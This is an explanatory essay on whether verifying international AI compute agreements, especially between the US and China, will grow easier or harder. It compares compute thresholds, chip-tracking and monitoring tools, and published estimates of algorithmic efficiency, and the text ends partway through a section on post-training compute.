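# Will Verifying AI Agreements Get Easier or Harder Over the Next Decade?

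## What checking an AI agreement involves

Verification, in both arms control and AI governance, is how one party to an agreement gains confidence that another is complying. States that cannot check on each other often forgo agreements that would benefit them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare this situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from restraint but each has reason to cheat.

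The United States and China have no AI agreement that either could verify. In September 2026 they agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to open a channel for incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither step has a mechanism for verification or enforcement. In November the two presidents agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included this commitment.

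A verifiable agreement needs a written rule about something outsiders can count. Most proposals use computing power (compute).

### Training runs and the hardware behind them

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a program adjusts over and over until the model predicts its training data well. A training run is the whole of that process. Developers give its size as the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP. The Nvidia H100, the chip that researchers use as a common unit, can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision usual in training, and a run that keeps thousands of them working together might achieve 40% of that. So, roughly:

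total FLOP = number of H100s × 4 × 10^14 × running time in seconds

On these assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. A developer willing to wait could instead use 3,200 H100s for two and a half years. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so the 90-day run would draw about 32 megawatts continuously.

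The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. A developer would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond OpenAI's Astra, one of the strongest current models, according to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article in Mint by researchers who think a global pause is feasible.

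Few companies can make such chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of the high-bandwidth memory used with them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and it depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors.

These facts make compute attractive to a verifier. Anyone can copy data and algorithms without leaving a trace, whereas chips are physical objects that an inspector can count and a supplier can withhold. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that scientists cannot yet inspect the inner workings of a model well enough to prove much about it to another party. Compute is therefore a proxy for what governments worry about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proving a run's size does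 not establish whether a limit on size addresses the danger.

### Compute thresholds in law and in proposals

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a law or agreement imposes reporting, monitoring or a ban. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk. A company developing such a model must notify the Commission, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

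California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers above it must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Both laws bind companies, and neither gives a foreign government the right to check compliance.

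Legislators in Europe and California expected their thresholds to become outdated. The Commission must amend the European threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, and consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who falls under the definition.

Thresholds in proposed treaties vary more widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring from 10^22. Scher and colleagues chose low figures because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that they estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would already exceed that limit. Koopmanschap and Barten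 collected the thresholds in other proposals. Among these, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25, while two separate proposals, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, set the ban at 10^27 and require licenses from 10^25. The last column of the table below applies the formula given earlier.

| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days |
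|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | 3 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban | 320 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, risk duties | 3,200 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Ban | 3,200 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Published reports | 32,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 | Ban | 320,000 |

A verifier of the strictest ban would have to look for 320 chips, which fit in about forty servers, while a verifier of the loosest would look for a site that draws as much power as a city. Because a developer can also run fewer chips for longer, some proposals limit hardware as well as total computation. Scher and colleagues would allow no group of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. A group of that size would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

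### An imagined agreement and three ways to break it

Suppose the United States and China sign a short agreement. Each must declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP before it starts, naming the site, the number of chips and the planned total FLOP. Each must also give the other a list of its AI chips and their locations, and let the other check both the list and the declarations. The agreement bans nothing. It resembles a scheme described by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out compute confirm the notice before granting access.

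Either side could cheat by training on chips it left off the list, diverting new chips to a secret site after signing, or using listed chips for an undeclared run while claiming that they serve customers. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, divide verification into three tasks that match these methods. Their guiding principle is that all capacity large enough for a violation must be under some form of control.

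The first task is to find undeclared capacity, and it succeeds when no unknown facility exceeds the threshold. Using public information, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has identified facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It can trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That is about thirty times the number needed for a 90-day run at the imagined threshold, but it is an upper limit on what one owner could be hiding, not evidence that anyone is hiding chips. Intelligence agencies may also know much more than Epoch.

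The second task is to track newly made chips from the factory through packaging and shipping to a listed site. This is practical for now because there are few manufacturers. If this tracking works, states would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins.

The remaining task is to check that known chips are doing what their owner declares, and the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed concentrate on it. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as thresholds fall, because satellite images reliably reveal sites of about 10,000 H100s, but smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary buildings. They also assume that somebody trustworthy carries out the controls. This assumption matters a great deal in the US-China case, because Washington would have to confirm that Beijing was tracking Chinese chips honestly, and Beijing would have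 to confirm the same about Washington's tracking of American chips.

### The tools

Inspectors can visit data centers, count chips and install cameras, and governments could start this almost immediately if they agreed to let each other in. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies may expose what a site visit misses, but their usefulness depends on how many people know what is being hidden and how loyal those people are.

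A chip registry records each AI chip, its owner and its location from the factory onward. Inspectors can compare the chips in a building with the registry and ask about any that are missing.

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, location, software or workload. It can replace some inspections, but anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can forge these statements.

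Off-chip monitoring relies on separate devices, such as power meters or network taps, so the verifier does not have to trust the chip. Engineers could add some versions to existing hardware, though Baker and colleagues caution that many of them have not yet been built or stress-tested.

Verifiers can combine these tools in what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls compute accounting. A data center keeps an hourly record of what its chips did. The verifier checks the entries, for instance by re-running a sample of the declared work on a computer both sides trust. The verifier then works out whether enough unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden or undeclared run.

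### Four meanings of "easier" and "harder"

Easier verification can mean that monitoring would catch smaller violations, is more likely to catch them in time, requires the checked state to grant less access, or costs less. One of these can improve while another gets worse.

Compute accounting gives a rough idea of the smallest violation auditors could detect. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all of their chip-hours by workload. They concede that plain logging would not withstand determined cheating, but estimate that additional audits under their proposed scheme could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all chip-hours, a fleet of 100,000 H100s, which performs about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, could hide 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a little less than one run at the imagined threshold. A fleet of a million could hide seven such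 runs, because with the same percentage error, the smallest violation auditors could catch would be ten times larger.

The more chips a violator uses, the less time others have to respond. An undeclared training run of 10^26 FLOP lasts 90 days on 32,000 chips, long enough for a suspicious government to request a visit, but only nine days on 320,000. The larger fleet is much harder to hide but leaves far less time to react to its misuse. Some verification methods, such as re-running old workloads, may prove a violation only after the model exists.

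Scher and Thiergart stress that physical inspections can often substitute for technical devices that are not ready. The inspected state may be reluctant to grant access, since an inspector who counts chips can also learn things of military or commercial value. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political obstacle to some agreements. Satellite images need no permission, but they show only the outside of a building. Attestation would be less intrusive than inspections, but a state that relied on it in place of inspectors might be less likely to catch a skilled forger.

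Cost is the least certain of the four. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic experts estimate that verification hardware built into chips would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. Running costs depend on the threshold. If the two governments lowered theirs from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, they would learn of smaller runs but would have to watch every owner of a few hundred chips.

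For a ten-year forecast, the most important comparison is between the compute a serious violation needs and the smallest amount that monitoring can detect. A serious violation here means a hidden training run that produces the kind of capability the agreement was supposed to reveal. If that run takes 32,000 chips in one place and satellites and inspectors can detect 10,000, cheating is risky. If better training methods reduce the requirement to 320 chips, the same monitoring misses it.

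Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Whether verifiers would then be better off depends on how far the compute needed for a violation falls during those five years.

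## The two opposing forecasts and what they disagree about

Researchers looking at the same trends disagree about whether verification will get harder or easier. The pessimistic forecast rests on the closing-window argument:

1. Monitoring misses AI computing sites below a certain size.
2. The compute needed for a given dangerous capability falls every year.
3. Monitoring improves too, but the smallest site it can detect shrinks more slowly than the site a violator needs.
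4. So at some date a serious violation will fit into a site that monitors cannot find.

How soon that date comes depends on the head start that monitors have and on two rates. Suppose a violator today needs a site k times as large as the smallest one monitors can detect. The size a violator needs halves every a years, and the smallest detectable size halves every b years. The two sizes meet after

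years until the window closes = log₂(k) ÷ (1/a − 1/b)

With made-up values of k = 8, a = 1 and b = 3, the window closes in four and a half years. It would close in three years if monitoring did not improve, and never if monitoring improved as fast as the violator's needs shrank. Doubling the head start, k, while leaving a and b unchanged adds only a year and a half.

One can therefore accept that dangerous AI is getting cheaper to train and still reject the conclusion. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether small sites are hard to find because of a fundamental limit or because nobody has yet proposed a good enough method.

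They also separate two reasons the violator's site shrinks. Better algorithms reduce the FLOP that a capability requires, so a treaty would have to lower its threshold to keep covering the same danger. Better chips leave the FLOP unchanged but let the same training run fit into a smaller building, and training methods that need little communication can split it among several buildings. Even a fixed threshold would therefore become harder to enforce.

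### Who expects verification to get harder

Koopmanschap and Barten give the most careful version of the pessimistic forecast. They call the threshold at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point" and look for one in each of their three tasks. Only the search for undeclared capacity clearly has one. Small sites look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer public records, so there are fewer potential whistleblowers and less evidence for investigators. If the search fails, a verifier sees only the compute that a government chooses to declare.

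Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the physical detectability of frontier runs "could erode within a decade" if distributed training, which splits one run across several distant sites, continues to scale. According to Ansari, governments can require chip designers to build in security features only while a few companies manufacture nearly all advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this period will end in about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and about 2036 in an optimistic one. Losing this leverage would not make a large data center harder to see, so governments could lose the leverage and the ability to detect runs at different times.

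Dean Ball reached a similar view by looking at domestic regulation. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an autumn 2024 post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes a dilemma for regulators. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more and more small companies. If regulators raise the threshold to spare those companies, they miss small models that match the large models of a year or two earlier. Distributed training, which Ball calls decentralized training, would also let customers evade a law requiring data centers to identify anyone who rents enough compute for a large run. A customer could split the run among several data centers and stay below the limit at each.

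Ball is less certain than his title suggests. He did not know whether developers could split a run among data centers with different owners or different kinds of chips, and he thought it unlikely that training would ever spread over millions of personal devices. He expected progress mainly because almost everyone in AI research would gain from it, including companies that cannot get enough electricity at one site and Chinese developers short of chips. That is a good reason to expect people to try, but it is little evidence of how far they will get. His example also depends on each data center's operator knowing only about its own customers. Ansari reports that split runs are hard to detect when providers do not share information, which suggests that sharing records would expose some of them.

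Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology makes a stronger claim in *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025). He argues that "artificial intelligence" is a collection of machine-learning applications running on a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. In his view, what people call AI is what this system does in general, and has done in primitive forms since the 1950s. To govern AI as such, governments would need total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. His earlier paper, *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), rejects even the term "AI" as a useful name for what is to be governed. On this view, compute never offered a workable way to govern AI, so there is no period of workable control that could end.

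Mueller's argument works well against attempts to control everything called AI, but less well against an agreement about the largest training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing compute on the narrower facts that AI hardware can be counted and its supply chain is concentrated. Those facts could change, and Sastry and colleagues expect compute to become somewhat less governable each year as training gets cheaper and less centralized. If ordinary computers could one day replace specialized AI chips in a dangerous training run, Mueller's description would fit much better.

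### Why verification might get easier

The opposing forecast starts from chips rather than buildings. Its premises come from several authors, including some who expect the search for hidden sites to fail:

1. A serious violation needs specialized AI chips, and only a few factories can make them.
2. A chip registry that starts at the factory would show that a chip is missing, however small the building it went to.
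3. Verifiers can check known chips individually, and research will improve their tools for doing so.
4. Governments can find most of the chips made before registration began.
5. So violations do not escape notice merely because they get smaller, and a well-funded regime will catch more of them over time.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. Distributed training will let many sites work together as one, and chips are more directly tied than buildings to the activity a treaty would regulate.

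Koopmanschap and Barten agree that chip tracking does not depend in principle on the threshold, but stealing enough chips in transit gets easier as a violation requires fewer of them. Secret chip factories, which they consider infeasible today, could also become practical once a violator needs only simpler chips. They expect these factories to remain easier to find than the small computing sites the factories would supply. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips. Harack and colleagues describe the most powerful of these as nearly as capable as specialized AI chips. If consumer chips were enough for a violation, a register that omitted them would be incomplete.

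Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for checking known chips: security features inside the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. They conclude that states "could eventually" verify compliance this way, because each layer, if fully built, could be enough on its own.

This design is appealing because its layers are redundant. Suppose each layer would miss a given violation half the time. If their failures were independent, all six would miss it only once in 64 cases. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but their analysis suggests that this holds better for big violations than for small ones. When only a few people run a small operation, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies may all fail to detect it for that same reason. Power sensors may also miss it,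 since a small amount of computing can fall within their margin of error. Baker and colleagues make these points about running a model on a small scale, but the points would apply equally to a small training run. The remaining two layers, the chips' own security features and the network taps, can help only on hardware that the verifier already knows about.

Harack and colleagues deliberately accept much of the pessimists' argument. They assume that distributed training will lose little efficiency, so a treaty must cover small data centers as well as large ones, and that algorithms may improve rapidly. They still find that many agreements could be verified without speculative advances in technology. Some, such as agreements to pool resources for a shared international project, need no new monitoring equipment. Rules on data-center computation would need new equipment in data centers and a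 jointly trusted facility to check the results.

These proposals do not solve the problem of finding hidden sites, however. Harack and colleagues rely on intelligence operations and satellite images to discourage states from leaving sites off their declarations, but satellite images are least reliable for small sites. Their optimism is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's pessimism if a chip registry leaves violators with few unregistered chips to hide.

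### The two sides often mean different violations

Baker and colleagues design their verification layers for activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. They chose this scale to track near-frontier development, so the threshold for "large" will rise as the industry grows. They concede that verification probably cannot indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed amount of compute or a fixed level of capability, which are the violations the closing-window argument is about.

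Suppose that at first only a frontier training run can produce a model that helps its users design a dangerous virus. The six verification layers, if they work, would detect that run. Some years later, a few hundred chips are enough to train an equally dangerous model, and a regime that monitors only frontier runs does not cover runs that small. Koopmanschap and Barten would say that the original rule had become unenforceable, while Baker and colleagues would say that verification had succeeded if governments had used the intervening years to prepare defenses.

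Whether a fixed limit or one that rises with the frontier is more useful depends on the danger. A virus designed by an AI model would be just as deadly if the model were five years behind the frontier, so an agreement to keep such models from existing needs a fixed limit. If two governments mainly fear that the other will gain a decisive military lead, the newest and largest training runs matter most, and a rising limit may work well.

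The two forecasts also concern different violators. Ball considers a customer trying to avoid a domestic rule, while Scher and Thiergart plan for a government with large resources. A national registry might stop the customer but fail completely against the government that runs it. So even if companies become easier to monitor, the US and Chinese governments may not find it easier to monitor each other.

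### The factual questions

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same violation in mind. It turns on questions that evidence could answer.

| Question | Answer that favors the closing-window argument | Answer that favors improving verification |
|---|---|---|
| How long will the compute needed for a fixed capability keep falling quickly? | For many years | It soon slows or reaches a floor |
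| How well does training work across many small sites? | Almost as well as in one data center | Much worse as models grow |
| Will a few companies still make nearly all advanced chips? | No, production spreads or goes underground | Yes |
| Can consumer graphics chips replace AI chips in a serious violation? | Yes | No, or a registry can cover them too |
| How many usable chips from before registration stay hidden? | Enough for a violation | Too few |
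| Can a state defeat chip security and external monitoring devices without leaving traces? | Yes | No, or only on a few chips |
| Will intelligence agencies and AI analysis find smaller sites? | More slowly than violators' needs shrink | At least as fast |
| How much further training does a freely downloaded model need to become dangerous? | Little | Nearly as much as a new model |

The answers depend on one another. If production stays concentrated and governments locate nearly all existing chips, better algorithms may do little for a violator who has no unregistered chips to run them on. If many chips escape registration, improved devices at declared sites will not help, and verification will depend on finding the hidden chips. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that a sensible cheater attacks the weakest part of a regime, so improving the other parts barely changes the chance of being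 caught.

### The forecasts do not settle the policy

People who expect the window to close disagree about how to respond. Ansari wants governments to fund research on verification hardware now, because developing and installing it may take most of the time available. Ball accepts compute thresholds as a stopgap but advises against basing anything lasting on them. He wants governments to strengthen their own institutions and learn to use AI well instead, and he fears that attempts to control AI development would lead people to do it in secret. Mueller favors rules for particular applications.

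Ansari and Ball could agree on the closing date and still disagree about what to do, because that depends on how much a few years of reliable verification are worth and on what governments could achieve in that time by other means. Governments could also try to postpone the date. Baker and colleagues mention limiting chip manufacturing and perhaps compute-intensive experiments with algorithms, though they warn that this would be costly. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying how far bans on research could slow the decline in the compute needed to violate an agreement.

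The optimistic forecast depends on what governments do, so it gives them no reason to wait. Chips will probably get faster and algorithms more efficient whether or not anyone signs a treaty, but a chip registry or a jointly trusted data center will exist only if governments pay for it. Harack and colleagues expect AI computation to remain largely unverifiable without the political will to build such systems.

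## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

The closing-window argument depends above all on how quickly a serious violation gets cheaper to carry out. It gets cheaper as developers find better training methods and data, which reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability (algorithmic efficiency), and as chips improve, which lowers the price of each FLOP (price-performance). These effects multiply, so if better methods cut the FLOP required by two-thirds in one year and better chips cut the price of a FLOP by one-third, the capability costs two-ninths of what it did before.

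### The formulas

Call the compute that a capability needs today C₀. Let a be the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, and h the factor by which price-performance grows. After t years:

compute needed = C₀ ÷ a^t

cost of that compute = today's cost ÷ (a × h)^t

chips needed = compute needed ÷ (speed of one chip × utilization × duration)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's top speed that a real run achieves. (In the closing-window formula, a stood for a halving time. A yearly factor of 3 corresponds to a halving time of about seven and a half months, and a factor of 6 to about four and a half.)

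Cheaper chips help a violator who is short of money, but they do not change how many H100-equivalents a run needs. Faster chips reduce the number of physical devices the violator has to hide. Rahman estimates in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that chip speed for 16-bit arithmetic grows 36% a year. At that rate, one new chip would replace four or five old ones after five years.

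### Price-performance

Price-performance is the easier of the two to measure. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, after inflation. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, this ratio grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), so h is about 1.5.

Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then at a rate close to doubling each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years with one big change of chip generation are a weak basis for a long forecast on their own, but a longer comparison gives a similar average rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, an average gain of roughly 1.5× a year.

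Epoch AI used top speeds from specification sheets and one typical price per chip. It warns that prices are especially uncertain in restricted markets. A violator who had to buy smuggled chips might pay much more than the typical price.

### Three ways to estimate algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure, because researchers have to work out how much compute a model would have needed with another year's training methods. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a statistical analysis of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The team found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold each year. This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

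That analysis assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by one of the same researchers, calls this assumption clearly false and says that correcting it could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different route. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that

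capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

where k measures how much capability extra compute buys and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they looked at families of models that one developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6×.

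This estimate is very sensitive to k. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must account for more of the progress. The Llama 2 family alone gives a gain of 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20×. Ho and colleagues do not know why the two differ so much. Their full range is 1× (no progress) to 50×.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The paper measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Its author, Aaron Scher, also led the treaty proposal with the 10^24 FLOP ban. For each of a series of score levels on a widely used benchmark index, he found the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least training compute, and fitted a line through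 them. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

The lines range from a twofold fall per year at one capability level to a 30,000-fold fall at another. The steepest line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic matched Grok 3's level with far less about a week later, which was too soon for better training methods to explain the difference. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another suspected outlier, the median stayed at 16×. He also compared two Chinese models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute.

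The method is still biased toward overestimating how fast the compute requirement is falling. Because it picks the model that used the least training compute at each capability level, models with underestimated compute are likely to set the trend. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and many use extra compute when answering, which the analysis does not count.

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
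|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Language models from 2012 to 2023, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmarks and three Llama families | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI (2025) | Cheapest models at each score level, 2023 to 2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (Scher's own best guess is 20×) |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | Author's judgment of all the evidence | 10× | 2–50× |

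Other writers have also estimated 3× or 4× a year, but these figures do not confirm one another because, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out, some are for the cost of training a model and others are for the cost of running one.

The right estimate for a hidden violation depends on whether the capability the violator wants already exists elsewhere. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the stronger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. A violator who wants an existing capability can use methods like this, so MIRI's catch-up rate is more relevant. If an agreement has kept everyone from reaching a capability, there is no stronger model to copy from, and the compute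 needed should fall more slowly.

### Why small developers may gain less

These estimates give a single rate for training runs of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models, removed modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain for small runs between 2012 and 2023. The 2024 analysis estimated a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

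Gundlach and colleagues' explanation is that the most important improvement saves compute mainly at large scale. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was introduced in 2017 and soon replaced an older design called the LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. If that trend holds up to the size of the large training runs of 2023, the Transformer needs about 350 times less compute at that scale. The switch to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data together account for 88% of the gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

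This would slow the decline for a small violator in two ways. First, a developer with few chips never reaches the scale at which such improvements help most. Second, part of the historical rate of decline came from developers scaling up an invention they already had, the Transformer. The efficiency of ever-larger modern models appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but does not grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A violator today already has the Transformer, so it would need improvements on it to reduce its compute needs further.

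A 100-fold gain over eleven years is about 1.5× a year, a reasonable low estimate for a. It may well be too low. The experiments used tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the result extrapolates the trend across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also covered methods only up to 2023 and did not test better data.

Better data may account for most of recent progress. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), although he sees signs that better algorithms have begun to contribute more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han used a small-scale experiment to compare improvements in models since 2019 with improvements in training text. The data mattered more, though they call it naive to conclude that work on models was unimportant. Against this view, Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in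 which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

The distinction matters for verification because good data may help small runs as much as large ones. Anyone can copy a carefully filtered dataset once its makers publish it. If most progress comes from data, violators with small runs will benefit too, and the 1.5× figure will prove too optimistic for the monitors.

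### A worked example

Take a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today. With the H100 speed and 40% utilization assumed earlier, a run of 100 days needs

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds) ≈ 29,000 H100s

The table shows how many H100-equivalents the same capability would need later if the run still lasted 100 days.

| Years from now | Efficiency grows 1.5× a year | 3× a year | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
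| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 19,000 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 13,000 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 3 | 8,600 | 1,100 | 130 |
| 5 | 3,800 | 120 | 4 |
| 10 | 500 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

All three rates lie within the published ranges, but after five years the violator would need a small data center at the slowest rate, a few racks at the middle rate and a single server at the fastest. Newer chips would reduce the number of devices further. If the compute needed falls 3× a year and chips speed up at Rahman's rate, the violator would need about 26 of the chips then on sale.

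The cost falls even faster than the compute needed, because each dollar also buys more computing power over time. At the 2025 price of about $26,000 per H100, the chips for today's run cost around $750 million, not counting servers, buildings or electricity. If price-performance grows 1.5× a year, the chips for the same capability would cost about $13 million after five years at the slowest rate in the table and about $410,000 at the middle rate.

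How quickly the treaty thresholds become outdated also depends heavily on this rate. The compute needed for this capability would drop below 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for Scher and colleagues' proposed ban, after about eleven years if it fell by a factor of 1.5 a year, four years at a factor of 3, and two and a half years at a factor of 6.

Uncertainty about a also makes the closing date uncertain. The made-up example in the previous section gave monitors an eightfold head start and let them halve their smallest detectable site every three years. The window would then close in about twelve years if a is 1.5×, two and a half years if it is 3×, and 16 months if it is 6×. Disagreement about a alone could therefore lead one person to expect verification to last a decade and another to expect it to fail within two years.

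### Why the trend may not continue

Extrapolating the highest rates over five years gives absurd results. If the compute needed fell 16× a year, a capability that now takes 29,000 chips 100 days would take one chip less than three days. At 60× a year, it would take one chip about five minutes. MIRI's estimate may be correct for the past two years, but the compute needed cannot keep falling that fast for long.

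Even a fall of 6× a year, sustained for five years, would go beyond what anyone has observed. It would cut the compute needed nearly eight-thousandfold, while none of the main trend lines in Scher's analysis covers a total fall of more than about a thousandfold at any one score level. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training today would then have to be achievable with a model of, for example, one billion parameters trained on about two trillion word fragments. This assumes that training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each fragment. There must be some minimum, because a model needs enough parameters to store its knowledge and enough training text to learn it from, but nobody knows what that minimum is.

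Some gains are also hard to repeat. For example, a developer can switch from raw web text to carefully filtered text only once. Much more text exists online than developers have used, but Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that high-quality text is scarce. Developers can have strong models write training data, which works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow AI progress but not stop it.

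An agreement might slow the trend. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab report that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If governments limited large runs, developers would probably make fewer such advances, and a violator would have fewer to copy. The imagined US-China agreement would not have this effect because it only requires declarations.

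Progress could also speed up if AI systems take over AI research. Epoch AI's newsletter post predicts that compute shortages would prevent an extreme acceleration in that case, but it still gives about a 15% chance of something like a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year. A gain that large would make any treaty threshold ineffective, so even a forecaster who trusts the slow estimates has to allow for a small chance that thresholds suddenly fail.

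For planning over the next five years, 3× a year seems a sensible middle case, with 1.5× and 6× as serious alternatives. The middle case is lower than most estimates of recent progress because those rates probably cannot last. Beyond five years, we can conclude little from the figures except that breaking a fixed limit will probably take far fewer chips.

### Capability that comes after pre-training

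The calculation so far assumes that capability depends on training compute. This was roughly true when developers used most of their compute for pre-training. They now also use large amounts for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, and for inference, where a finished model can work longer on each answer.

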